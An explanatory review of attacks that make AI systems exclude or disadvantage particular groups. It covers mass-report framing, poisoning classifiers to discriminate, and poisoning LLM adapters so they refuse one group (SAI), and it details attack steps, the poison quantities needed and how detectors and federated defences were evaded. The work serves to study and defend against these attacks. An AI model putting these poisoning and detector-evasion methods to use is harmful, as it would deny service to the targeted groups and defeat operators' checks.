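An ordinary chatbot conversation is private, so strangers have nothing to report. Using mass reports to exploit a model's bias matters more where an AI moderator controls access to a shared space, such as a forum or group chat, or where a provider acts on complaints about a customer's application. Mass reporting has been documented in practice and the bias has been measured, but people have only argued, not shown, that attackers deliberately combine the two.

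### Misbehaving in a group's name

An attacker can also behave badly while posing as a member of the group, so that a system that learns from abuse starts to block real members. Security researchers demonstrated the principle long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, some intrusion-prevention systems extracted patterns, called signatures, from suspicious network traffic and blocked all later traffic that matched. These systems were meant to stop new computer worms before anyone had studied them.

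Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how to use an automatic signature generator for denial of service. The attacker sends traffic that looks like a worm but also contains content found in legitimate requests. The system learns that content as a signature and then blocks genuine users, much as an allergic body attacks something harmless. Chung and Mok demonstrated the attack's practical impact and noted that machine learning researchers had already worried about a similar problem.

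One defence is to check each new signature against a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argued that this does not work when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and devised two attacks that get past it. The defence is likely to protect small groups especially poorly, because a general sample will contain little of their traffic.

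Antivirus software has the same weakness. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) describes how an outsider can make a harmless system log match a known malware signature, so that the antivirus program deletes the log.

An AI provider's abuse detector might learn from features such as language, country, network, writing style and the program that sends the requests. Suppose it blocks any combination of features once a share θ of the requests with that combination are abusive. If the group sends N genuine requests, of which a share a already counts as abuse, the attacker has to send more than

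N × (θ − a) / (1 − θ)

abusive requests that carry the group's features. With a threshold of one half and a natural abuse rate of 1%, a group that sends 2,000 requests a day takes 1,960 abusive ones to frame. A group that sends 50,000 takes 49,000. Small groups are therefore much cheaper to frame.

Existing bias makes this attack easier but isn't necessary. If the detector already mistook a tenth of the small group's harmless requests for abuse, a would be about 0.11 and the attacker would need 1,560 requests instead of 1,960. He also changes the detector by giving it misleading examples, but he doesn't change the language model behind it.

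Chung and Mok demonstrated this attack against network defences, but it has only been argued to work against AI services. Real detectors are more complicated than a single threshold, and many judge each account on its own record, which would make framing much harder.

### Sorting faces with an unmodified classifier

An attacker has to find a bias before exploiting it, and a search program may be able to find one. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, took an image-safety classifier from Falcons.ai, which labels pictures "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), and used it to sort photographs of faces by ethnicity. They did not alter its weights or training data, and their program used only the scores that the classifier returned for each picture.

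The program searches for a mask, a fixed pattern of changes to brightness, colour, compression and shape that is applied to every photograph. The mask should make the classifier label faces from one group "normal" and those from the other "nsfw". The program starts with 32 random masks, tests each on 400 faces per group, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. A search runs for up to 1,000 generations and so makes as many as 32 × 800 × 1,000 = 25.6 million queries, though it reuses many of the same faces. Each search took about five hours on one graphics card.

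On faces labelled black or white, the masks from three runs sorted 73%, 84% and 86% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A vote among the three masks raised this to 87%. Accuracy was much lower for age (over 25 or not) and gender, at 64% to 66%. Blurring or recompressing the photographs made little difference, so an operator could not rely on either as a defence.

Cerreta and Costa ran everything on their own computer. Against a live service, 25.6 million queries would cost $25,600 at an illustrative price of $1 per thousand images, and a rate limit would slow the search or make it easier to notice. The search also needs the classifier's scores, and a service that returned only the label would give it much less information.

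The experiment may also be weaker evidence of the classifier's own bias than the title suggests. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the mask made the classifier label white faces "nsfw", which Cerreta and Costa take as a hint, though not proof, of bias in its training data. But their scoring rule rewards labelling one group "normal" and the other "nsfw", so unless the search could swap the groups, the rule determined which one was labelled "nsfw". Light and dark skin also differ in brightness, so a mask that changes brightness could separate the two groups even if the classifier had learned nothing about ethnicity.

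The attack sorts people but does not deny them service. The attacker submits the photographs himself and reads the labels. To shut a group out, he would have to get the mask onto other people's pictures, for instance through a photo filter they choose to use, on a service that rejects whatever the classifier labels unsafe. Under the best mask, the classifier labelled 211 of 250 white faces and 31 of 250 black faces "nsfw", so such a service would have turned away 84% of the white faces and 12% of the black faces. These rejection rates are inferred from the published counts, and Cerreta and Costa did not test such a service.

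## Poisoning a classifier so that it discriminates

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, often by giving a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to grant a loan, admit a student or publish a post. It learns from past cases, each labelled with the right answer. An attacker who can add false cases or change labels can make it turn down one group more often. The attacker needs no trigger, because members of the group set off the behaviour by applying.

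Several of the main studies date from 2020 and used models that are tiny by today's standards, so their results are now largely of historical interest. But many organisations still use small models for decisions about people, and the studies' reasoning still applies to those models.

### How a few false cases change the answer

Suppose a model judges an applicant by the majority among similar past cases. The training data contain 40 cases like hers, 36 labelled yes and 4 labelled no. If an attacker adds 33 false cases labelled no, the count becomes 37 no to 36 yes, and the model refuses everyone like her. In a training set of 20,000 cases, the false ones make up less than 0.2%.

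Unlike nearest-neighbour classifiers, most classifiers are trained to agree with as many labels as possible. False cases in the training data therefore shift the boundary between yes and no, and more cases get the answer the attacker wants. The shift is largest where false cases are numerous compared with genuine ones, so an attacker needs only a few to affect a small group.

Poisoning that targets a small group barely changes overall accuracy. If the group makes up 2% of users and accuracy for it falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. A test on 5,000 cases has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the fall could be mistaken for chance variation. Anyone who separately measured accuracy for the group's members in the same test, about 100 people, would see the problem.

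Accuracy also does not show which mistakes the model makes. The table shows one way accuracy for 100 members of a group, half of them qualified, could fall from 90% to 60%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 45 | 15 |
| Qualified but refused | 5 | 35 |
| Unqualified but accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Unqualified and refused | 45 | 45 |

The model now refuses 70% of the group's qualified members, up from 10%. If the 30 new mistakes had been wrongful acceptances, accuracy would still have fallen to 60%, but the model would not have refused any more qualified members.

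### Searching for the most harmful cases

Instead of writing false cases by hand, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, had a program search for the ones that discriminate most. Their measure of discrimination was the disparate impact ratio:

D = share of the disadvantaged group that gets a yes / share of the advantaged group that gets a yes

D is the share of one group that gets a yes from the classifier, divided by the share of the other group that does. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other get a yes, D is 0.5. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The demographic parity difference subtracts the two shares instead of dividing them.

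D changes in jumps, which makes it hard to search on, so the program maximises a smoother quantity:

L = sum over the disadvantaged group of loss(case, yes) + λ × sum over the advantaged group of loss(case, no)

The loss is a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the stated label. The weight λ is the size of the disadvantaged group divided by the size of the advantaged group, so that both count equally. L is large when the model predicts the negative label for the disadvantaged group and the positive label for the advantaged one.

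The program takes a real case, flips its label and adds it to the training data. It then calculates how a small change in the case's features would alter the trained model and so raise L. It makes that change, keeping the features within the range found in real data, and repeats until L stops rising. An attacker with full access uses the real model and its training data, while one without access trains a substitute model on similar data and hopes that the false cases also work on the real one.

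Solans and colleagues tried both versions on artificial datasets of 2,000 cases and on COMPAS, records of 6,167 Florida offenders that researchers use to predict rearrest within two years. Both versions widened the gap on COMPAS with a modest loss of accuracy. Once the false cases exceeded about 20%, the substitute version became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough that an operator would probably notice. False cases optimised against logistic regression, a simple model with a straight boundary, also worked well on support vector machines and naive Bayes, but less well on decision trees and random forests.

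Poisoning can widen the gap between groups without shutting more people out. On the artificial data, the poisoned models wrongly refused fewer members of the disadvantaged group than before, and the gap grew because they wrongly accepted many more members of the advantaged group. But on COMPAS, wrongful refusals of the disadvantaged group rose.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed a faster method, called anchoring, that needs no gradients. The attacker picks an accepted member of the disadvantaged group and adds false cases from the same group, with similar features but labelled as refused. The attacker also picks a refused member of the advantaged group and adds similar false cases from that group, labelled as accepted. In the experiments, the false cases started out with exactly the same features as their targets. One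 version chose targets at random, and another chose those with the largest number of similar neighbours, so that the false labels would affect more people.

Their other attack is a search like the one by Solans and colleagues, but with a different objective:

accuracy loss + λ × (1/N) × sum of (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of z, and dᵢ is the person's distance from the boundary, positive on the yes side. The second part is the covariance between group and decision. With two people from each group, the covariance is 0 if all four have d = 1. If the two disadvantaged people move to d = −1, it rises to 0.5. The attacker sets λ according to how much he cares about discrimination compared with general damage.

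Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. The covariance attack widened the gap between men and women most. Anchoring usually did better than Solans and colleagues' objective, but Mehrabi and colleagues ran that objective inside their own search program, so they did not compare the original attacks. An attack designed only to lower accuracy had little effect on fairness. Some tests used as many false cases as genuine ones, far more than most attackers could expect to insert.

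### Aiming at one subpopulation

These attacks set one large group against another. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) targets much smaller groups, defined by combinations of features such as education, race and gender. The attacker can only add cases to the training set. He never sees the model's parameters or its training data, but he has a separate set of similar data and, in most tests, knows the model's design. He takes cases from the chosen group in his own data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

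The attack size α is the number of false cases the attacker adds for each genuine member of the group in the training data, so the attacker adds αm cases for a group of m members. A successful attack lowers accuracy a lot inside the group (target damage) and little outside it (collateral damage).

One test trained a neural network with a single layer of ten units on UCI Adult, a set of 48,843 US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. At α = 2, its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Jagielski and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 records, so this attack needed at most about 200 false records.

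They also used a program to find vulnerable groups by clustering similar records. The table shows the accuracy loss on the income data in percentage points.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by features, worst hit | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| Groups defined by features, average of worst five | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Groups found by clustering, worst hit | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
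| Groups found by clustering, average of worst five | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

These figures overstate what an attacker could expect, because they cover only the groups that turned out to be hit worst. The groups are also small, so a few people can change a percentage considerably, which may be why the damage sometimes falls as the attack grows. For the five worst-hit groups found by clustering, the collateral damage at α = 1 averaged 1.4 points.

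The method also worked on images and film reviews, and it usually did more damage when the developer retrained a whole large network instead of only its last layers. At α = 2, the worst-hit group of reviews lost 20.3 points when the developer retrained only the last layers of the language model BERT, and 50.6 points when the developer retrained all of it. Larger models may learn more specific rules for each group, as Jagielski and colleagues suggest, so small models aren't necessarily the most exposed.

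They also proved a limit on automatic defences. If a learner makes a separate decision for each of k subpopulations, then for any dataset of n cases, some attack with at most n/k false cases will change the model more often than not. With 20,000 cases and 100 subpopulations, that is 200 cases, or 1% of the dataset. Real models don't always decide group by group, and a person who checks a carefully labelled sample from each group could still catch the attack.

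TRIM, a defence that repeatedly discards the training cases the model fits worst, does not always work. In one image test it removed all the damage to a group that had lost 48 points, but increased the damage to another group from 24 points to 26. If false cases dominate a group, the model fits the genuine ones worst, so TRIM discards those instead.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many false training cases it takes to make a model get at least half of a group wrong. They used linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary, and stronger attacks than label flipping. The unpoisoned model already got at least half wrong in 1,602 of the 4,338 groups of low earners in the income data.

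The number of false cases needed to attack the other groups varied widely. For female clerical workers recorded as unmarried, the attack required false cases equal to 2% of the training data, or about 310. For those recorded as "not in family", it required 7%, or about 1,100. The two groups were similar in size, and the unpoisoned model classified both perfectly.

Neither a group's size nor the model's original accuracy on it was a good predictor of how many false cases an attack needed. A better predictor was how well a model could fit the genuine data while getting the group wrong. If such a model fits almost as well as the unpoisoned one, a few false cases are enough to make training produce it. But if it also has to misclassify many of the group's neighbours, the attacker needs enough false cases to outweigh their genuine labels. Rose and colleagues tested only linear models, so neural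 networks may behave differently.

### Attacks that withhold a yes

The income results are weaker evidence of exclusion than they seem. Most people in the targeted groups were low earners, and Jagielski and colleagues gave the false cases the opposite of a group's usual label. The poisoned model therefore probably mistook more Black women with a high-school education for high earners, and a lender relying on it would have lent to more of them. Rose and colleagues likewise tried only to get low earners classified as high earners. An attacker who wants to exclude a group has to choose one whose members the model should usually approve.

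*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a neural network trained to find signs of pneumonia in a set of 26,684 chest X-rays. For one group of patients at a time, the researchers changed between 5% and 100% of the positive labels to "no finding". The network then missed more pneumonia in that group, while its overall performance held up. Patients whose pneumonia is missed might wait longer for treatment or get none.

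Across three network designs, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group and those aged 40 to 60 were the least. The damage sometimes spread to similar patients. For example, an attack on those aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60. The damage also carried over to two outside collections of about 191,000 and 231,000 X-rays, except for patients under 20, who hardly appear in either.

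Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable, which is too strong. When half of the under-20s' positive labels were changed, the network's miss rate for pneumonia was still 4 percentage points lower for them than for patients overall. When three-quarters were changed, it was 5 points higher. Somewhere in between, the two rates are equal, and a hospital that compared groups would see no disparity, even though the model would serve young patients much worse than an unpoisoned one. The hospital could detect this by comparing the model with an older one it trusts. To make the rates equal, the attacker also has to change more than half of the group's positive labels, and a doctor who rechecked a sample of them would probably notice.

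### Attacks that need no gradients

The search programs described above calculate gradients, so they need a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. This rules out decision trees and many other common classifiers. Label flipping and anchoring avoid this requirement, but Chan and Tong (2025) argue in *Adversarial Bias* that earlier methods of this kind left much of an attacker's capability unused.

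Chan and Tong's attacker trains a substitute model and looks for members of the disadvantaged group whom it accepts and members of the advantaged group whom it rejects. He adds copies of some of these cases with the opposite label and retrains the model, then uses its current answers to choose which group to work on next. He builds several sets of false cases and keeps the one that best combines discrimination with overall accuracy. On a range of models, Chan and Tong report larger gaps between the groups than earlier attacks produced, with similar or slightly lower accuracy.

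They also proved that the idea works on naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies separate pieces of evidence. For each answer y, it computes

score(y) = P(y) × P(group | y) × P(feature 1 | y) × P(feature 2 | y) × …

and picks the answer with the higher score. The attacker adds equally many yes and no cases overall, or whatever numbers make the two totals equal, so P(y) favours neither answer. He picks the features of the false cases at random, so they gradually stop telling the answers apart. Every false case from the disadvantaged group has the label no, and every one from the advantaged group the label yes. With enough false cases, group membership is the only evidence left, and the model refuses the whole of one group and accepts the whole of the other.

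An attacker may need to add a great many false cases to make a classifier discriminate. Suppose the genuine data contain 1,000 yes cases and 1,000 no cases, with 300 from the disadvantaged group in each, so that group membership doesn't help predict the outcome. If the attacker adds 100 group members labelled no and 100 non-members labelled yes, the group makes up 400 of 1,100 no cases and 300 of 1,100 yes cases, and membership favours a refusal by 1.3 to 1. Adding 1,000 of each raises the ratio to 4.3 to 1, but half of the data are then false.

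Chan and Tong assume that the attacker has the training data and that the classifier takes each person's group as an input. Lenders are often not allowed to use race or sex as an input. A model without that input could still discriminate through features that correlate with the group, such as postcode or occupation, but the proof does not cover this case.

### Whether fairness constraints make poisoning easier

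Developers who want to prevent discrimination can train a model under a fairness constraint, a rule that error rates or approval rates must be nearly equal across groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that this can make the model easier to poison. They studied equalised odds, which requires groups to have the same rates of wrongful refusal and wrongful acceptance. False cases in the training data lowered the accuracy of constrained models by more than an attacker could lower that of ordinary ones. They could also widen the gap between groups on new data, even though the models obeyed the rule on the training data.

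A constraint that equalises error rates across groups gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training cases come from one group, and an attacker adds 40 false cases to it. These make up 0.4% of the data but a sixth of the group, so the group's error rate is measured partly on false cases. If the model can't fit them, it can still satisfy the constraint by making more mistakes about everyone else.

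Theorists have since disagreed about how general the problem is. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that on some data a small share of false cases can do great damage to any learner that must choose one fixed rule from a given set, and that the damage is worse when groups are small. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, replied that this depends largely on the restriction to fixed rules. If the learner may make some decisions at random, a demographic parity constraint adds little to the damage, because the loss of accuracy stays proportional to the share of false data, as it would be with no constraint. If the constraint equalises only wrongful refusals, the loss grows with the square root of that share, so 1% of false data could reduce accuracy by something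 like ten percentage points. Under some other fairness constraints, the learner remains highly vulnerable even with randomness.

Dropping the fairness constraint would not solve the problem, because Solans, Jagielski, Chan and their colleagues all poisoned models trained without one. An unconstrained model may suit an attacker who wants to exclude a small group quietly, since the harm stays within the group and overall accuracy hardly changes. Under a constraint, more of the harm may spread to other users, where the operator is more likely to notice it. Chang and colleagues' findings are a good reason to check the labels of small groups with special care, but they do little to justify training without regard to fairness.

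### Who could change the training data

Researchers mostly assume that the attacker can tamper with the training data, which is most realistic when the public supplies the data. Spam filters, which Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008, learn from mail that strangers send. Solans and colleagues mention online surveys, where a few ill-intentioned people can submit false answers.

A bank's loan records are much harder for an outsider to poison. Each poisoned record would have to be a real loan to someone who resembles the group and then doesn't repay. With 50 genuine members and α = 2, the attacker would need 100 such loans. Submitting bad applications wouldn't help much, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

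Insiders have an easier task. Solans and colleagues suggest that the developer of a tool that predicts reoffending could select training data that disadvantages a group. Kulkarni and colleagues list several possible sources of falsified medical labels, including a biased automatic labelling program, a doctor with a financial interest and an intruder who intercepts the finished dataset. The attacker may not need patients' records to target a group, because other models can estimate age and sex from the X-ray alone. An insider could often discriminate more directly, for example by changing the approval threshold for certain postcodes, but false labels are easier to pass off as ordinary mistakes.

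The attacker may have a motive other than harming the group. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might poison a government agency's model to discredit it by making it look unfair, or to bias credit decisions in his own favour.

None of these studies documents a real attack of this kind, but ordinary prejudice can produce the same kind of mislabeled data. If a bank's staff spent years marking good applicants from one group as bad risks, its records already contain the false labels an attacker would have had to add.

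## Poisoning a language model so that it refuses a group

Developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples that pair a dangerous question with a polite refusal. A few hundred of these examples, or about 3% of the fine-tuning data, can make a model much safer. An attacker can add examples of the same form that pair a refusal with harmless questions from or about one group, so that the model learns to refuse those questions too.

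In August 2025 three researchers described this attack, which they called Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI), and tested it on several open models. Alignment here means the training that makes a model keep to its developer's standards. The planted refusals described earlier affect every user, or every user whose request contains a trigger sentence, whereas a model poisoned with SAI still answers nearly everyone. The attacker has nothing left to do after training, because any mention of the group in the conversation triggers the refusal, and members of the group often mention it themselves.

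### What the attacker controls

In the main version of the attack, the attacker publishes a poisoned adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of user-made adapters and that people often install them after at most a quick check. In the other version, the attacker takes part in federated learning and sends poisoned updates to the central server.

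The researchers trained the adapter on about 10,000 examples. Most were ordinary instructions with good answers, and a small share were harmless questions about the target, each paired with a refusal. The set also included the same questions rewritten to be about another group, with real answers. Without these, the model might learn to refuse questions on those subjects regardless of the group. A language model can write all this material, so preparing it takes little effort.

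The researchers chose four targets: the US Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers. The questions for the party and for men were about the target, while those for gamers and lawyers came from a member of the group. Only the attacks on gamers and lawyers are therefore group-targeted denial of service in the strict sense, because refusing questions about a target censors a topic.

### How often the models refused

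For each target, the researchers sent the model 100 questions, then the same questions with another group in place of the target. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a typical apology and GPT-4 confirmed that nothing useful followed. The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers | Other groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
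| Llama-7B | 91 | 87 | 88 | 85 | 2.6 |
| Llama-13B | 93 | 88 | 90 | 88 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 90 | 86 | 89 | 88 | 2.4 |

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on a standard helpfulness test and still declined harmful requests, so someone who checked only these two things before installing the adapter would have found nothing wrong.

The model refused less often when less of its training data was poisoned. At 2%, or about 200 examples in 10,000, it refused 68% of questions about the target. A narrower target needed much less poison. When the attack covered the Democratic Party only on healthcare policy, 0.2% was enough to make Llama 2 7B refuse 73% of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B refuse 76%.

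The researchers also claim that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, or 10 examples in 10,000, can bias a model. The closest support is the healthcare result, which used twice as much poison and concerned one party on one subject. They also tested detectors on an adapter with 0.1% poison, but that test measured whether detectors could identify the adapter, not how many people it would shut out. The results for whole groups start at 1% poison, so it is doubtful that 0.1% would be enough to exclude one.

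The percentage of poisoned examples matters less than it seems in the adapter version of the attack, because the attacker assembles the whole training set and can poison as much of it as he likes, as long as the model stays useful. A low percentage matters to an attacker who can only slip examples into data that other people will train on.

### A medical chatbot and a CV screener

ChatDoctor is an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their name, age, gender and ethnicity before it gives advice. Researchers built a version from Llama-7B with a poisoned adapter, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors, along with safety examples. They asked it 100 medical questions as a South Asian patient and the same 100 as patients of other ethnicities. With 1% poison, the chatbot refused 23% of the South Asian patient's questions and very few of the other patients'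 questions.

The attack was also tested on nine other kinds of chat application, including business, education and career advice, that add the user's profile to each prompt. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, refusals reached 40% for the targeted ethnicity and stayed below 10% for another ethnicity. The attack was less effective on questions that GPT-4 wrote for the experiment than on the applications' own test questions.

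Another experiment excluded people who were not themselves users of the model. An employer's system used Llama 2 13B to summarise each CV against a job description and then judge the candidate from the summary. The poisoned examples trained the model to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. A refusal contains no information about qualifications, so the candidate scores badly and the system rejects them. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the system rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford graduates, compared with 2% when the researchers changed only the name of the university. They report a demographic parity difference of about 27 points, but subtracting the two rates gives 25.

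The employer in this example gets an answer for every CV and has no reason to complain. The candidate gets a rejection letter and can't know that neither a person nor the model assessed the CV.

### What further training removes

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens SAI without removing it. The researchers further trained Llama 2 7B with a poisoned adapter on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through these examples, the model still refused 27% of questions about men, 26% of those about the Democratic Party, 20% of those from lawyers and 19% of those from gamers, compared with 88% to 93% in the main tests of this model.

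The 150 passes of training removed most of the refusals, but few developers would train for that long on a small dataset, and a model that turns away one lawyer in five is still discriminating. Refusals also persisted in ChatDoctor, where the 23% rate was measured after the medical training.

### The detectors that missed it

PEFTGuard is a program that inspects an adapter's weights without running the model. It is trained to recognise poisoned adapters using a large collection of clean and poisoned ones, to which the researchers added SAI adapters aimed at other targets. They then tested it on ten new SAI adapters with between 0.1% and 12% poison. It labelled all ten clean, though it caught adapters poisoned by other kinds of attack. Ten is a small sample, and a detector that catches a quarter of such adapters would still miss ten in a row about one time in 18.

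The researchers also tried two detectors that monitor the model's neurons as it processes a prompt. One measures how strongly the neurons fire, and the other counts how many fire above a threshold. They trained both on 400 normal prompts and 400 malicious ones, half of which were questions about men that a poisoned model refuses. The detectors were at least 98% accurate against two older attacks triggered by a fixed phrase. Against SAI, with questions about the Democratic Party, their reported accuracy was between 5% and 13%.

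These figures make sense as the share of poisoned prompts that the detectors caught. They can't be accuracy in the usual sense, because half of the 200 test prompts were normal and random guessing would have scored about 50%. Reversing the verdicts of a detector that is right 9% of the time would also make it right 91% of the time. The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine the share caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and these fit this interpretation almost exactly. On that reading, the detectors missed about nine poisoned prompts in ten, which is still a failure, though less strange than 9% accuracy.

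The researchers explain this by saying that the detectors had no information about which topic the attacker had chosen. The training examples may also have played a part. Half of the normal prompts came from safety training, where refusal is the correct response, so the detectors had learned that refusals are often normal.

A third kind of defence filters the training data by discarding the examples that are hardest for the model to learn, on the theory that a model learns clean examples faster than poisoned ones. In a test on Llama-7B, discarding half of the data removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random discarding would have removed. This defence could only help someone who trains on other people's data, since an attacker who builds his own adapter would not run it.

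### Why a refusal is a small change

The researchers argue that SAI is hard to detect because a safety-trained model can already refuse requests. The attacker only has to make it start its answers with an apology more often, whereas making it give a quite different answer requires changing the whole response.

They put this in terms of KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Let p be the probability that the original model refuses a certain question, and α the probability that the attacker wants. The smallest possible change, in units called nats, is

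D(α, p) = α × ln(α / p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

Suppose the original model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time and the attacker wants it to refuse 90% of the time. The first term is 0.9 × ln 90, about 4.05, and the second is 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.99), about −0.23, so the change is about 3.8 nats. If the attacker instead wants the model to give, 90% of the time, an answer that it would originally give once in a million times, the first term rises to about 12.3 and the change to about 12.1 nats, more than three times as much.

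Making the model give a new kind of answer can take even more poisoning if the attacker also wants to change which answers of that kind it picks, because this adds a term to the formula that is never negative. Refusals don't require this change, because any apology works.

The argument depends on p being fairly large for refusals, which seems reasonable for a cautious chat model, as the experiment with user biographies showed. But the researchers' formal statement is too strong. Under it, refusal is the smaller change if the model was already at least as likely to refuse as to give the new answer, or if the new answer needs any reshaping. The second condition is not enough. If a model refuses a question once in a million times and gives a slanted answer 1% of the time, making it refuse takes 12.1 nats, while making it slant its answer takes 3.8 nats plus the reshaping. Refusal is the smaller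 change only if the reshaping takes more than about 8.3 nats.

The experiment run to support the theory has a related limit. The researchers trained small adapters for Llama 2 7B on 100 prompts, once with refusals as the answers and once with answers the model would not normally give. The refusals needed smaller updates to the adapter. But the researchers chose the other answers for being unlikely, so they tested the theory where it was most likely to hold.

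The theory also doesn't show that SAI is undetectable. SAI needs a much smaller change to the model than other attacks do, but it raises the chance of a refusal on the targeted question from 1% to 90%. A detector that can compare the model with the original could find this difference if it happened to test the right question.

### One participant in ten

In the federated experiments, ten participants each held 500 training examples, 3% of them for safety. Over 30 rounds, they sent adapter updates for Llama 2 7B to a server, which averaged them. In data poisoning, the attacker trained normally on poisoned examples. In model poisoning, the attacker also changed the training objective to reward refusals on the target and penalise them elsewhere.

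When one in ten participants was malicious, the shared model refused on average 59% of the targets' questions under data poisoning and 66% under model poisoning. When two in ten were malicious and the target was the Democratic Party, the rates rose above 90%. The table shows the percentage of questions refused when the server used different defences.

| Server's defence | Data poisoning: target | Data poisoning: other topics | Model poisoning: target | Model poisoning: other topics |
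|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 13 | 98 | 2 |
| m-Krum | 92 | 11 | 96 | 2 |
| FreqFed | 94 | 10 | 97 | 3 |
| Mesas | 93 | 8.5 | 96 | 5 |
| AlignIns | 91 | 7 | 94 | 4 |

All four defences look for updates that stand out. m-Krum, for instance, keeps the updates closest to most of the others, and AlignIns compares each update's direction with that of the previous round's combined update. The defences stop the older attacks, whose updates are unusual. But the SAI updates lay closer to the previous round's shared model than the honest participants' updates did, so a filter that removes the updates furthest from that model would remove honest ones first.

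This requires much more poisoned data. Two participants in ten hold a fifth of all the training data, whereas the adapter attacks worked with 1% or 2% poison. In a project with thousands of participants instead of ten, an attacker would need to control hundreds to hold the same share. Data poisoning also made the model refuse 13% of questions on other topics, which users would probably have complained about.

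### How far to trust the results

With only 100 questions, a refusal rate of 23% has a margin of error of about eight points, so ChatDoctor's true rate could be from 15% to 31%. The gaps between groups are still far too large to be due to chance.

The test questions probably made the attack look more effective than it would be against real users. A language model wrote them for the same four targets that appear in the poisoned examples, so the training and test questions are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble what real gamers or lawyers ask. The attack's weaker results on GPT-4's additional questions in the nine chat applications suggest that the refusal rate depends a good deal on wording.

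The models came out in 2023 and 2024 and have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's leading chatbots. People most often use adapters to customise small open models, so the results apply more to that use than to a large company's own chatbot. How a much larger model would respond to the same proportion of poisoned training data is unknown.

Each prompt also stated who the user was or whom the question concerned. ChatDoctor asks for a patient's ethnicity, so the attack does not have to infer it. A general chatbot often doesn't know the user's group, and SAI would then affect only people who mention it. People who suspected that this caused the refusals could leave it out, but patients whose ethnicity matters to the diagnosis would then get worse advice.

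No case of SAI in real use is known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would probably mistake the poisoned model for an over-cautious one, which is common. The matched questions described earlier would easily reveal a gap of 20 points if the tester included the right group.

### Models that slant their answers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) studies models that answer, but with a planted slant. The attacker is the company or person who builds the model. Such an attacker doesn't need to hide the poisoned data, so the paper tests poisoning rates from 5% to 100%.

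They compared using specific words as triggers with using topics, testing Llama 2 7B on the subjects of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Another model scored each answer's negativity from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13. Word triggers raised the average to about 0.2, and the best topic-based attack raised it to between 0.37 and 0.48. Planting a positive slant hardly worked, and the lowest average was 0.11.

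Das and colleagues found that the original model assigned higher probability to the negative training answers than to the positive ones. This fits the principle behind SAI, that behaviour a model is already likely to produce is easier to plant. It also means that counting refusals would not be enough, because a model that never refuses can still serve members of a group badly by giving them hostile answers when they ask about it.

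They also tested two ways of removing the slant. CROW trains the model further to make its internal activity more consistent from layer to layer. It left the strongest negative attack partly in place and removed a substantial part of the model's general knowledge. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces any word to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. It worked better and did little harm, but it needs two models in memory and doubles the computation.

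Neither group of researchers tested CleanGen on SAI. In principle it is well suited to countering this attack, because a planted refusal makes the suspect model nearly always begin with an apology where the clean model rarely would. But CleanGen needs a clean model that the operator trusts, and none exists if the attacker trained the original model.

### Backdoors that need both a group and a trigger

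Anyone who compares groups can detect SAI, which is a weakness for the attacker. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, avoided this with a backdoor that harms one group only when a trigger is also present. They attacked models that take both images and text, and poisoned 10% of the training data. The trigger combined a faint pattern over the whole image with text added to the question.

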